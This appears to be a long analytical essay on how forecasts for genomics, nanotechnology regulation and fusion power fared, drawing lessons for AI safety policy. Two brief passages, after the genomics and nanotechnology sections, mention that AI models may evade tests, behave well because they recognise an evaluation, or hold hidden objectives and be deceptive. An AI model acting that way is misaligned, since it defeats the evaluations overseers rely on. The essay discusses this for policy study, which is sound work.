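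Evans and colleagues put worldwide spending on genomics at almost $3 billion a year. They pointed out that smoking, inactivity, poor diet and alcohol cause much of the early death in rich countries, yet US agencies spent far more on genomics than on behavioural and social research. They didn't want to make deep cuts to genomics, but they thought inflated expectations had distorted funding priorities. This doesn't prove that the money spent on genomics was wasted, because nobody can say how much a larger behavioural programme would have achieved, but it is a reason to compare the options more carefully.

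The project also committed 5 percent of its annual research budget to studying the ethical, legal and social effects of genetic knowledge. Its workshops helped produce recommendations against genetic discrimination, which the Clinton administration endorsed. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. The act does not cover life or disability insurance.

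The case for this law didn't depend on the medicine arriving on time, because an employer can turn someone away over a test result that predicts nothing. Collins had said in 1999 that nobody had yet brought a claim of genetic discrimination to the federal agency responsible for employment cases, so one could argue that Congress was solving a problem that hardly existed. But he also warned that people might refuse to join genetic studies for fear of losing their jobs or insurance, which could slow research even if no employer ever acted on a result.

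In Britain, the government's 2003 white paper on genetics set aside £50 million over three years to prepare the National Health Service for genetic medicine. Much of this preparation was useful for single-gene disorders, which doctors could already diagnose. The white paper also proposed making it a crime to test someone's DNA without consent, and Parliament did so the following year. Like the American law, this protection was worth having regardless of how well the tests worked.

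Regulators of consumer tests had to deal with the promise more directly, because by 2010 companies were selling genetic risk predictions to the public. Collins had warned in 1999 that tests could be rushed to market before anyone had properly validated them. He took such tests himself and found the results "rather riveting", though many of the predictions had limited medical value. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration told 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports until it had authorisation. In 2017 the agency allowed the company to sell reports on genetic risk for ten conditions.

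The agency required evidence of what a test could do now. Such a requirement matters most when tests are weak, so slow progress in genomics made the agency's rules more useful. The delay hurt the parts of the plan that needed accurate predictions, such as training family doctors to manage patients like John. Collins had called this training an urgent need, but in 2010 those doctors still had few predictions worth acting on.

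### Revising the promise

Collins marked his own forecasts in 2010. He reproduced a list of six predictions he had made for that year:

- genetic tests would be available for a dozen conditions;
- ways to reduce the risk would be available for several of them;
- many family doctors would begin to practise genetic medicine;
- genetic testing of embryos would be widely available and fiercely debated;
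- the United States would ban genetic discrimination;
- access to genetic medicine would remain unequal.

He judged that all six had come true "with some caveats". That is probably fair, but the six predictions were much easier to fulfil than the story about John. Under the predictions, a test was a success if people could get it, whereas John's tests had to predict disease well enough to guide his treatment. Two of the six concern discrimination and inequality, and could have come true without any progress in prediction.

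Collins was more candid in the rest of the article, where he called the effects on clinical medicine "modest" and wrote that the project "has not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". It had led to some successes, including new cancer drugs and tests that predict whether a woman with breast cancer needs chemotherapy. He also renewed the promise. He expected the missing heritability to be found as the technology improved, and risk prediction to get better within about five years. He cited what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate a new technology's short-term effects and underestimate its long-term ones. This may be true of genomics, but anyone who relies on it can explain any disappointment by saying that it is still too early.

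Wade (2010), in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, reported that medicine had yet to see "any large part of the promised benefits". Evans and colleagues expected great benefits, but over decades. They blamed the exaggeration on researchers who needed funding, governments that wanted economic growth, companies selling tests, and the press. Brown gives a similar account of why early promises exceed sober forecasts.

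In 2015, when Collins was director of the National Institutes of Health, the US government launched a large programme in precision medicine, which aims to fit prevention and treatment to each person's genes and circumstances. In *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, Joyner and Paneth (2019) argue that the 1999 lecture was an early template for the claims made about precision medicine, and that its predictions had still not come true. They call for fewer promises and more debate. Their criticism applies more strongly to the programme's publicity than to Collins, who had admitted in print that the results were modest, though his admission doesn't seem to have made the next promise much smaller.

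The technical forecasts did much better than the medical ones. Collins reported that the cost of sequencing DNA had fallen about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009, and he expected a complete genome to cost less than $1,000 within three to five years. The price fell to roughly that level in the mid-2010s and has kept falling. When he wrote, researchers had published the complete genomes of 13 people. By 2025 the British research project UK Biobank had sequenced nearly half a million (*Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, 2025).

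With so many genomes, researchers could look for the missing heritability directly. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the genetic similarity among 347,630 people with their similarity in 34 traits and diseases. This method measures the total influence of the variants without identifying the ones responsible. On average, the DNA accounted for about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives. Part of the remaining gap may be an error in the estimate from relatives, because relatives also share environments, as *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* explains.

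So most of the missing heritability was in the genome, much as Collins expected. But the variants that Wainschtein and colleagues could identify explained, on average, only 31 percent of the heritability due to common variants and 11 percent of that due to rare ones. Together, these make up a little under a quarter of the heritability estimated from relatives. The study was limited to people of European ancestry, and its estimates were less precise for diseases than for traits such as height.

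Any genetic score is also limited in what it can predict. Wainschtein and colleagues estimated that the variants they measured account for about 23 percent of the differences in people's susceptibility to chronic ischaemic heart disease, the kind John was supposed to avoid. A score that used all of those variants perfectly would still leave most of the differences unexplained.

Some discoveries have been valuable for treatment even though they predict little. Association studies helped show that the gene BCL11A controls whether adults make the fetal form of haemoglobin. Doctors can now treat sickle cell disease by editing the DNA that regulates this gene, a therapy that British and American regulators approved in 2023. Researchers didn't need a complete account of the disease to develop it, because they only had to find one good place to intervene.

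Researchers who found 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet were in a similar position to geneticists with a long list of variants, because identifying components does not guarantee that anyone can predict outcomes from them. Most of the 101 variants were genuine discoveries, but they added nothing to what a doctor could learn by asking questions and measuring cholesterol. A safety team should likewise check whether its features improve on behavioural tests before relying on those features. The comparison is imperfect, and some of the differences favour interpretability. Researchers can record everything a model computes, change one feature and run the same conversation again. Nobody can rerun a woman's life with one variant changed, and much of what causes heart disease is outside her DNA. But training may teach a model to evade a test, a problem that geneticists don't face. Paynter and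 colleagues could also check their score against 777 confirmed cardiovascular events, and nobody has a comparable record of models with naturally occurring hidden objectives.

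## Nanotechnology: rules that waited for the science

Regulators of genetic tests could ask a company to show that its test worked, but in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, companies were selling new materials before anyone had dependable ways to measure their hazards. Two British academies recommended precautions in 2004, but the first general American reporting rule came in 2017. Meanwhile, the field had quietly replaced one promise with a different one while still using the name nanotechnology.

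### Two promises under one name

K. Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecular assemblers, machines that would hold reactive molecules in precise positions so that they bonded as planned. Assemblers could build almost anything, including more assemblers, with atomic precision and no pollution. Drexler thought they would open the solar system to settlement and bring people close to immortality. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves could threaten all life on Earth.

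Most of the scientists who took up the word were doing something else. They made particles, tubes and coatings that measured less than about 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Familiar substances can behave differently at this scale, partly because of quantum effects and partly because small particles have more surface for their weight. For spheres of diameter *d* and density *ρ*, the surface area per gram is

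6 / (*ρd*).

A gram of titanium dioxide, a white pigment also used in sunscreen, has a surface area of about 1.4 square metres if its grains are 1,000 nanometres across, and about 71 square metres if they are 20 nanometres across. Chemical reactions take place at surfaces, so the finer powder may be more useful and may also be more toxic.

### A trillion dollars by 2015

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000 to coordinate research across federal agencies. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and the detection of tumours only a few cells in size. He said some of these goals might take 20 years or more. None of them needed an assembler, though readers of Drexler could easily imagine one. Federal agencies put more than $10.5 billion into nanotechnology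 research between 2001 and 2009, according to *Nanotechnology* (2010), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

The National Science Foundation's forecast of a trillion-dollar market by 2015 was the best-known number in the field. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* states it more carefully: nanotechnology would "affect" about $1 trillion of products within 10 to 15 years. The estimate drew on information from industry. Dividing it by half a million dollars of output per worker gave a forecast of 2 million workers. A white paper by the consulting firm Cientifica, quoted in Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, later put the number of workers at 200 million.

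A product can be worth far more than the nanotechnology in it. IndustryWeek's *Nano-Growth* explains that the forecaster Cientifica counted the full price of every product, so a $100 drug containing ten cents' worth of nanomaterial added $100 to the market. Lux Research, another forecaster, counted whole Chevrolet Impalas because one component contained nanoparticles. Nanomaterials themselves made up $3.6 billion, or about 0.24 percent, of the roughly $1.5 trillion that Lux expected for 2010.

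Later estimates differed just as widely. *The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011) put the 2009 market at about $250 billion. PCI Magazine's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available* describes a Lux study that found a market of more than $1 trillion in 2013. BCC Research's *Nanotechnology* (2010) counted mainly nanomaterials and the tools for working with them, and expected a much smaller market.

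| Source of the figure | What it covers | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, forecast | Products that nanotechnology affects | 2015 | $1 trillion |
| Cientifica, forecast | Full price of products, without semiconductors and electronics | 2015 | $1.5 trillion |
| Roco, estimate | Market resting on nanoscale knowledge | 2009 | About $250 billion |
| Lux Research, estimate | Revenue from products containing nanotechnology | 2013 | Over $1 trillion |
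| BCC Research, forecast | Mainly nanomaterials and tools | 2015 | Nearly $27 billion |

The trillion-dollar forecast came true two years early on the wide count, but on BCC's count the 2015 market would be less than 3 percent of the promised size. Neither count helps much in deciding how much research to fund, because a funder would want to know how much less the car or the drug would have been worth without the nanomaterial.

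A 2006 National Academies review called assessments of nanotechnology's economic impact "speculative" at that stage. Even so, Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) observed that the figure seemed to be "the standard justification" for requesting money for any nanotechnology project.

### How the machines dropped out

Drexler's assemblers were an awkward part of this programme because they were seen as dangerous. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules called fullerenes, was a leading advocate of a national research effort. He thought assemblers were impossible and that talk of their dangers could reduce public support for the field. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men debated these claims.

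Smalley had objected in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers, and that his machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do in living cells.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they could make. Enzymes work in water, and nothing in biology can produce a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler had in mind an equally precise chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was, because it had "eluded us for centuries".

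Drexler answered that his design contained no enzymes either. It was a miniature factory, with conveyors to carry molecular parts and positioning devices to press them together. He said that controlling where molecules meet would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would work reliably this way. He ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children."

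Drexler was right that Smalley had first attacked a design nobody was defending. But he answered the question about chemistry mostly with calculations from his own earlier book. Calculations can show that a reaction is physically possible, but not that a machine could carry out billions of different ones without a serious mistake, and nobody had built even a simple version to test this.

The letters appeared on December 1, 2003, two days before the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act became law. The act called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, the parts arrange themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze, whereas Drexler wanted a machine to put each part in place. The New Atlantis, a magazine, argued that politicians discussing nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's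 vision in mind and thought they were investing in it. If so, they ordered a study of something much easier than the technology they thought they were funding.

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) quickly concluded that self-assembly was feasible, since manufacturers already used it to make membranes and simple sensors. It then considered the harder question of building complex systems with molecular precision.

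One difficulty is that errors accumulate. If each join between two parts fails with probability *ε*, an object with *n* joins comes out perfect with probability

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nε*).

If joins fail at a rate of one in a million, an object with a million joins comes out perfect about 37 percent of the time, and one with ten million joins about 0.005 percent of the time. A gram of diamond contains some 5 × 10²² atoms. Drexler could still be right, because factories and living cells both correct errors as they go, but such a system would have to correct a very large number of them.

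The committee found that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient these manufacturing systems might become. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which flew within a lifetime, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The committee thought research that could produce experimental demonstrations was the most appropriate to fund. Drexler's own organisation, the Foresight Institute, took this as encouragement in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, a generous but not false reading.

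The original promise of assemblers had been neither kept nor refuted, and they still had no expected date. The name "nanotechnology" and most of the money had gone to the new materials, which could be judged by their sales figures.

### The warning of 2004

In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a study commissioned by the British government. They were concerned about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes that people might breathe in or that might escape into water and soil. They were less concerned about self-replicating machines, and found no evidence that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future.

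The academies concluded that safety tests on the ordinary form of a chemical don't show whether its nanoparticles are safe, and that some nanoparticles would be more toxic than the same weight of larger particles. Carbon nanotubes might be toxic in similar ways to asbestos. There were few published studies on inhaling manufactured nanoparticles, and almost no information about effects on species other than humans.

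Scientists hadn't settled what to measure. Workplace limits usually specify a weight of dust per cubic metre of air. Grinding a powder into grains a fiftieth of the diameter gives the same weight 50 times the surface area and 125,000 times as many particles. A limit that protects workers from the coarse powder might therefore be far too lax for the fine one. The academies asked Britain's workplace regulator to compare limits based on weight with limits based on the number of particles, and to consider stricter limits in the meantime.

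Several of their other proposals didn't depend on better measurements. They wanted factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles "as if they were hazardous", and regulators to treat the nanoparticle form of a chemical as a new substance. They also wanted a ban on releasing free nanoparticles to clean up pollution until someone had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. Rules like these cost money if the particles turn out to be harmless, but they give the manufacturer, who wants the restriction lifted, a reason to pay for the research.

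The academies saw no case for a moratorium on making nanomaterials, because most exposure was in a small number of workplaces and particles fixed inside a product seemed unlikely to escape. They recommended a middle course between halting production and waiting for the science.

### The American voluntary programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a different default. Under US law, a chemical is new if it isn't on an official inventory, and companies must notify the EPA before they make a new one. In January 2008 the agency decided that a nanomaterial was new only if its molecular identity differed from that of every chemical on the inventory. Fullerenes counted as new, but nanoscale titanium dioxide did not because ordinary titanium dioxide was already listed, even though the two might carry different risks.

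EPA relied on companies to volunteer information on existing chemicals. In its notice *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (January 28, 2008), the agency invited them to fill in an optional form about their nanomaterials. Companies could also join an "in-depth" programme to produce new test data. EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to encourage them to take part.

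By the end of July, 16 companies and associations had reported on 91 materials. By December 8 the total had risen to 29 companies and associations and 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in the in-depth programme, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). GAO's report gives a final count of 31 companies and 132 materials. The EPA estimated that these materials were about 10 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market.

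The agency thought the programme could be "considered successful", and it had learned a good deal about what companies were making and how they handled it. But very few companies had sent in studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) criticised the same gap more bluntly. Companies with worrying results also have the least reason to volunteer them, which makes a voluntary sample hard to generalise from.

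The EPA could order tests, but the law made this difficult for a poorly understood material. The agency first had to find either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment would be significantly exposed. The first finding required some of the evidence the tests were meant to provide. The second was easier to make for chemicals produced in bulk than for materials that may be harmful in small amounts.

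In 2010 the agency planned to propose three rules that December, covering reporting, new uses and testing. It proposed the reporting rule in April 2015, more than four years late, and published the final version on January 12, 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) describes it as the first federal environmental regulation to require reporting specifically for nanoscale materials.

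EPA's 2017 rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials*, requires companies to report once on each material, including how much they make, how people might be exposed to it and any health information they have. It doesn't require them to test anything. The agency had to decide when two versions of a material differ enough to need separate reports. One criterion is a change of more than seven standard deviations in a property such as surface area. For a powder that averages 50 square metres per gram, with a standard deviation of 5, that means a change of more than 35 square metres per gram.

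Immature science explains only a little of this delay. In 2008, companies could already have reported what they knew, and the agency needed a workable definition more than a new toxicity test. The law firm mentions years of development, many public comments and scrutiny by the White House budget office. The EPA expected the rule to cost industry about $28 million in its first year, compared with the about $1.7 billion a year that federal agencies had been spending on nanotechnology research.

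### European duties with substitute tests

The EU revised REACH, its main chemicals law, while some test methods were still unsuitable. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018) requires companies that register a chemical to describe its nanoscale forms and assess their risks. Where a standard method might fail, the European Commission specified a substitute or asked the company to justify its choice of method.

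For example, regulators often estimate whether a chemical will build up in living things by measuring how readily it dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, rather than water. That measurement often isn't meaningful for solid particles, so companies must consider how well the particles stay dispersed in a liquid. A common test for genetic damage exposes bacteria to the chemical, but some nanoparticles can't get through the bacterial cell wall and would pass the test even if they can damage DNA. In those cases companies must use mammalian cells or another recognised method. The Commission left further guidance on the test methods to the EU's chemicals agency.

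These substitutes are imperfect, but a company has to produce some relevant evidence or explain why it can't. The Commission also did not treat a clean result as reassuring when the test couldn't have detected the problem.

The time between the warning and the first binding duty depends on which duty we count.

| Binding duty | Date | Time since the July 2004 report |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on individual new nanomaterials, including one company's carbon nanotubes | 2008 | About 4 years |
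| EU labelling of nanomaterials in cosmetics | July 2013 | 9 years |
| US reporting rule for nanoscale materials in general | January 2017 | 12.5 years |
| EU requirements for nanoscale forms under REACH | January 2020 | 15.4 years |

The early American controls show that a regulator could act quickly when the law classed a material as new. The harm done by the later delays is hard to estimate, partly because the missing reports would have been some of the best evidence. The materials may have been mostly harmless, in which case waiting saved companies some paperwork, but regulators didn't know that at the time.

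### Ethics for technologies that don't exist

Philosophers were arguing in the same years about whether to think about assemblers at all. Alfred Nordmann, in *If and Then* (2007), criticised a pattern he saw in writing on the ethics of nanotechnology. An author begins by saying that if some technology became possible, such as a direct link between brains and computers, it would raise certain problems. Soon the author is discussing those problems as though the technology were on its way. Anyone who asks whether it is plausible then seems to be avoiding the ethical question. Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce, and that people shouldn't waste it on implausible futures when current developments need it.

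Rebecca Roache, another philosopher, replied in 2008 that probability can't be the only guide, because an unlikely development may deserve attention if enough is at stake. Supporters of anticipatory governance, such as David Guston of Arizona State University, answered differently. They compare several plausible futures instead of trying to predict which one will happen. They also involve the public and bring social scientists into laboratories. Their aim is to make institutions better at responding while they can still influence a technology. On this view, thinking about a machine can be useful practice even if it is never built.

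I find Nordmann's description of the vanishing "if" convincing, and it applies to promises as well as fears. The argument that attention is scarce is weaker here. The two academies discussed self-replicating machines only briefly and focused on particles that workers were already handling. Binding rules still took years, so attention seems to have been less scarce than data and legal authority. The slow response to nanoparticles also gives little support to the claim that practice on imaginary cases prepares institutions for real ones, though the claim is plausible.

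Amodei's advice against requiring interpretability scans yet, and the EU's decision to postpone its high-risk AI rules until standards were ready, both resemble the EPA's position in 2008. The history of nanomaterials suggests that a government waiting for a better test can still make companies report what they know, and should set a date for doing so, since the EPA took nearly nine years to replace a voluntary form with a compulsory one. The comparison breaks down in testing, since an AI model, unlike a nanoparticle, may behave well because it has recognised the test. Its developer may also replace it within months, but a nanomaterial will probably still be on sale when toxicologists finish studying it. Precaution is easier with nanomaterials too, because a factory can use filters and gloves and keep selling the product, whereas nobody has an equally dependable way to contain a capable model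 that may be deceptive.

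## Fusion: seventy years of dates for a power plant

Physicists have been giving dates for fusion power since 1955, whereas molecular assemblers never had a due date. Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei and releases energy, as in the Sun. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse readily only at around 100 million degrees, when the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Researchers either hold the plasma in a magnetic field or use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so fast that it fuses before it flies apart.

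They usually measure success by the gain,

*Q* = fusion energy released / energy used to heat the fuel.

A machine breaks even at *Q* = 1. A power plant needs a much higher *Q*, because it loses energy in heating the fuel and in turning the heat from fusion into electricity.

| Forecast | Milestone | Target | Position in December 2026 | Slip so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva conference, 1955 | Controlled fusion energy, widely taken to mean electricity | 1975 | No power plant | 51 years |
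| Geneva conference, 1958 | Break-even | About 1968 | Reached with lasers in 2022 | 54 years |
| US plan, 1976 | Demonstration plant | 1998 | Not built | 28 years |
| US law, 1980 | Engineering test device | 1990 | Not built | 36 years |
| US law, 1980 | Demonstration plant | 2000 | Not built | 26 years |
| US advisory committee, 1990 | Demonstration plant | 2025 | Not built | 1 year |
| ITER, 2006 | First plasma | 2016 | Due in 2034 | 18 years |
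| US laser programme | Ignition | 2012 | Reached in December 2022 | 10 years |

### Bhabha's two decades and the ZETA claim

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. He predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner" (quoted in IAEA, 2008). Time's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a prediction of useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative.

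Bhabha pointed out that the first fission reactor had run less than fifteen years earlier, and engineers were already planning commercial ones. But a fission chain reaction sustains itself at ordinary temperatures once enough uranium is arranged correctly. A fusion plasma has to stay hot and dense even though it tends to escape, and nobody in 1955 knew how hard it would be to confine.

In January 1958 British researchers reported that their ZETA machine, a ring-shaped tube of plasma, was emitting neutrons, which fusion produces. John Cockcroft, who directed the laboratory, told reporters he was "90 per cent certain" that the neutrons came from a controlled thermonuclear reaction, meaning fusion caused by heat. One newspaper announced "A sun of our own". Physicists at the laboratory then found that the neutrons' energies varied with direction, which wouldn't happen in a uniformly hot plasma.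 The neutrons came from collisions involving a small number of nuclei that instabilities in the plasma had accelerated. The laboratory withdrew its claim in May.

The IAEA calls Cockcroft's statement a reasonable, honest estimate. That is fair, since someone who is 90 percent certain should be wrong one time in ten. He had also claimed less than the headlines did. That September, he agreed with a colleague that break-even might take ten years, and that it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was feasible. This was longer than Bhabha's forecast, and Cockcroft noted that the American physicist Edward Teller expected an even longer wait.

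### The plan with five dates

American planners later tried to estimate what it would cost to have a fusion power plant by a given date. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) sets out five levels of effort, called Logics, because Congress and the White House would decide how much to spend.

| Logic | Funding | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 until it runs (1978 dollars) |
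|---|---|---|---|
| I | A steady research budget | Perhaps never | Not estimated |
| II | Moderate growth, with projects waiting for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Ample, within reason | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Every reasonable request met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II would cost more than Logic III, mainly because it would keep laboratories staffed for longer. The dates also depended on scientific results. Under Logic III, the planners would assess the leading design in 1979. If they waited until 1983 for more information before choosing the next machine, the demonstration plant could slip from 1998 to 2004 even if funding was not cut.

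In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, Congress adopted roughly the Logic III date, setting a goal of a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The act also required an engineering device by 1990 to test components with a burning plasma, one heated largely by its own fusion reactions. Legislators wrote that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". In *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, President Carter (1980) wrote of "considerable confidence" that researchers could achieve controlled fusion. According to Physics Today, the Energy Department had argued that an earlier version of the bill was unrealistically ambitious.

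Congress had found that the programme's funding needed to rise by 25 percent in each of 1982 and 1983, and to double in real terms within seven years. But the act left these increases to be decided in annual budgets. Before adjusting for inflation, funding rose by 15 percent in 1982 and 2 percent in 1983. By 1987 it was 29 percent lower in real terms than in 1980.

### How much the missing money explains

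*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* gives yearly figures for U.S. spending on magnetic fusion, which can be compared with the spending Logic III required.

| Budget year | Planned under Logic III (millions of 1978 dollars) | Actual (millions of 1978 dollars) | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 332 | 81% |
| 1982 | 755 | 328 | 43% |
| 1986 | 794 | 229 | 29% |
| 1989 | 875 | 196 | 22% |
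| 1978–1998 in total | 15,514 | about 4,630 | 30% |

From 1980 onwards, the programme received less than even Logic II called for. Its funding was closest to Logic I, and the planners had warned that at that pace a practical fusion system "might never be built". Nobody paid for the programme their 1998 forecast described, so the forecast was never tested, and the lack of a plant doesn't show that it was wrong.

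Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, has an interest in this defence. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), he writes that the government never implemented the 1980 act, which Carter signed just as the energy crisis was ending. Dean also thinks a compact test machine planned for the early 1990s would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if anyone had built it.

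Planners moved the date back as funding fell short. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, if funding rose immediately. That put the demonstration plant 35 years away, compared with 22 years in 1976. The committee wanted the annual budget to reach $620 million by 1996, but Congress provided $244 million. The AIP, a physics organisation, reported that in 1995 a presidential panel still considered the dates reasonable "if the necessary funds are available". A year later, government advisers restructured the programme around basic science and gave no date for a plant.

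Funding explains much less of the earlier delay. Between 1955 and 1975, annual US spending on magnetic fusion rose about ninefold after inflation, but plasmas kept escaping. The best advance of the period was the Soviet tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that held plasma far better than rival designs.

The large American tokamak TFTR, which the government did fund, also fell short. The planners expected it to start in mid-1981, but it started in December 1982. At its best, in the 1990s, it produced about 11 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of roughly 0.27. The European machine JET reached about 0.67. Dean describes these results as "approximating" break-even, which is generous. Both machines taught researchers a great deal, but their results make it hard to believe that the 1976 programme failed to produce a power plant only because it lacked money.

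Missed dates gave legislators a reason to cut fusion's budget, and the cuts pushed the dates back further. AIP's *Congressional Hearing on Restructured Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996) describes a subcommittee chairman complaining of a "40-year, $14 billion" programme that ignored budget realities. Forecasters may be honest when they give a date that depends on unlikely funding, but a government planning its electricity supply also needs to know how likely that funding is.

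### ITER's schedules

ITER, a very large tokamak under construction in southern France, is a better example of delays that have little to do with a lack of money. Europe, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are paying for it. The project grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. Its early delays were partly financial, since the partners couldn't agree to build it in the 1990s. The United States withdrew in 1998 and rejoined in 2003.

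The partners signed the construction agreement in 2006, and the project's managers have since changed its dates three times.

| Schedule | First plasma or start of research | Deuterium-tritium operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 2016 | December 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The start was ten years away in 2006 and still ten years away in 2024.

The ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) argues that this comparison makes the latest delay look worse than it is. The first plasma planned for 2025 was a brief, low-energy test, after which engineers would have spent years installing missing parts. The machine that starts in 2034 will be more complete. ITER's managers prefer to measure the delay by full magnetic energy, which slipped three years, from 2033 to 2036, and by deuterium-tritium operation, which slipped four. Those milestones matter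 more for the science, but the project also set the 2025 date itself, and meeting it would have given the first public evidence that the assembled machine worked.

The managers gave several reasons for the delay. The pandemic closed factories, components that nobody had made before proved difficult, some important parts needed repairs, and parts of the schedule had been "too optimistic". Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* adds that the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding. Neither source lists a shortage of money as a cause, though the delay itself made the project more expensive.

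Assembly has gone better since then. Workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that they lowered the seventh into place in late November and that the last two should follow by mid-2027. This is encouraging for the 2034 date, though much of the difficult work of connecting and testing the machine comes later.

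Even if ITER succeeds completely, it will not be a power plant. Its main target is a *Q* of at least 10, with 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, in pulses of 400 seconds. It has no equipment for turning the heat from fusion into electricity.

### Ignition, ten years late

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California achieved the ignition it had promised, but ten years late. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium. Computer simulations had predicted ignition by the end of a dedicated campaign in 2012. But in the experiments, the capsules collapsed unevenly, and some of their outer material mixed with the fuel and cooled it.

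NIF is a useful test of the argument about money because it was well funded, mainly for nuclear weapons research. While Congress cut funding for magnetic fusion in the late 1990s, funding for laser fusion roughly doubled, from $241 million in 1996 to $508 million in 1999. The laser programme still missed its date by a decade, mostly because the physics was harder than researchers had expected from simulations. The funding kept the facility running long enough for them to find out why it had missed the date.

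On December 5, 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, about 1.5 times as much. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. A plant that turned 40 percent of the fusion energy into electricity would have recovered 1.26 megajoules, or about 0.4 percent of what the lasers drew.

To break even on electricity, a laser plant needs

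gain × laser efficiency × conversion efficiency = 1.

NIF's lasers turned only about 0.7 percent of their electricity into light on the target, so the gain would have to be about 370 to break even on electricity. With 15 percent efficient lasers, a gain of 17 would be enough, though a commercial plant would need considerably more to have electricity to sell. The plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day at most.

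NIF's designers built it for experiments, so its lasers' inefficiency doesn't undermine the ignition result. But the date when fusion "produced more energy than it used" depends on which energy is counted as used.

| Fusion energy compared with | First exceeded |
|---|---|
| Energy absorbed by the fuel | 2013 |
| Energy the hot fuel was losing | 2021 |
| Laser energy delivered to the target | 2022 |
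| Electricity used by the facility | Not yet |

In 2021 many physicists were already willing to call the result ignition, because the fuel was heating itself faster than it cooled. But the National Academy of Sciences had adopted a stricter definition in 1997, which required more fusion energy than laser energy. Under that definition the 2021 result didn't count, and there was little dispute about the 2022 result. The definition still required much less than generating electricity, which is the promise most people associate with fusion.

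### The companies' dates

Private companies have set much earlier dates. Most expect a viable plant by 2035, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026) reports that investors put a record $3.8 billion into fusion startups in the first eight months of 2026, but that no experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes.

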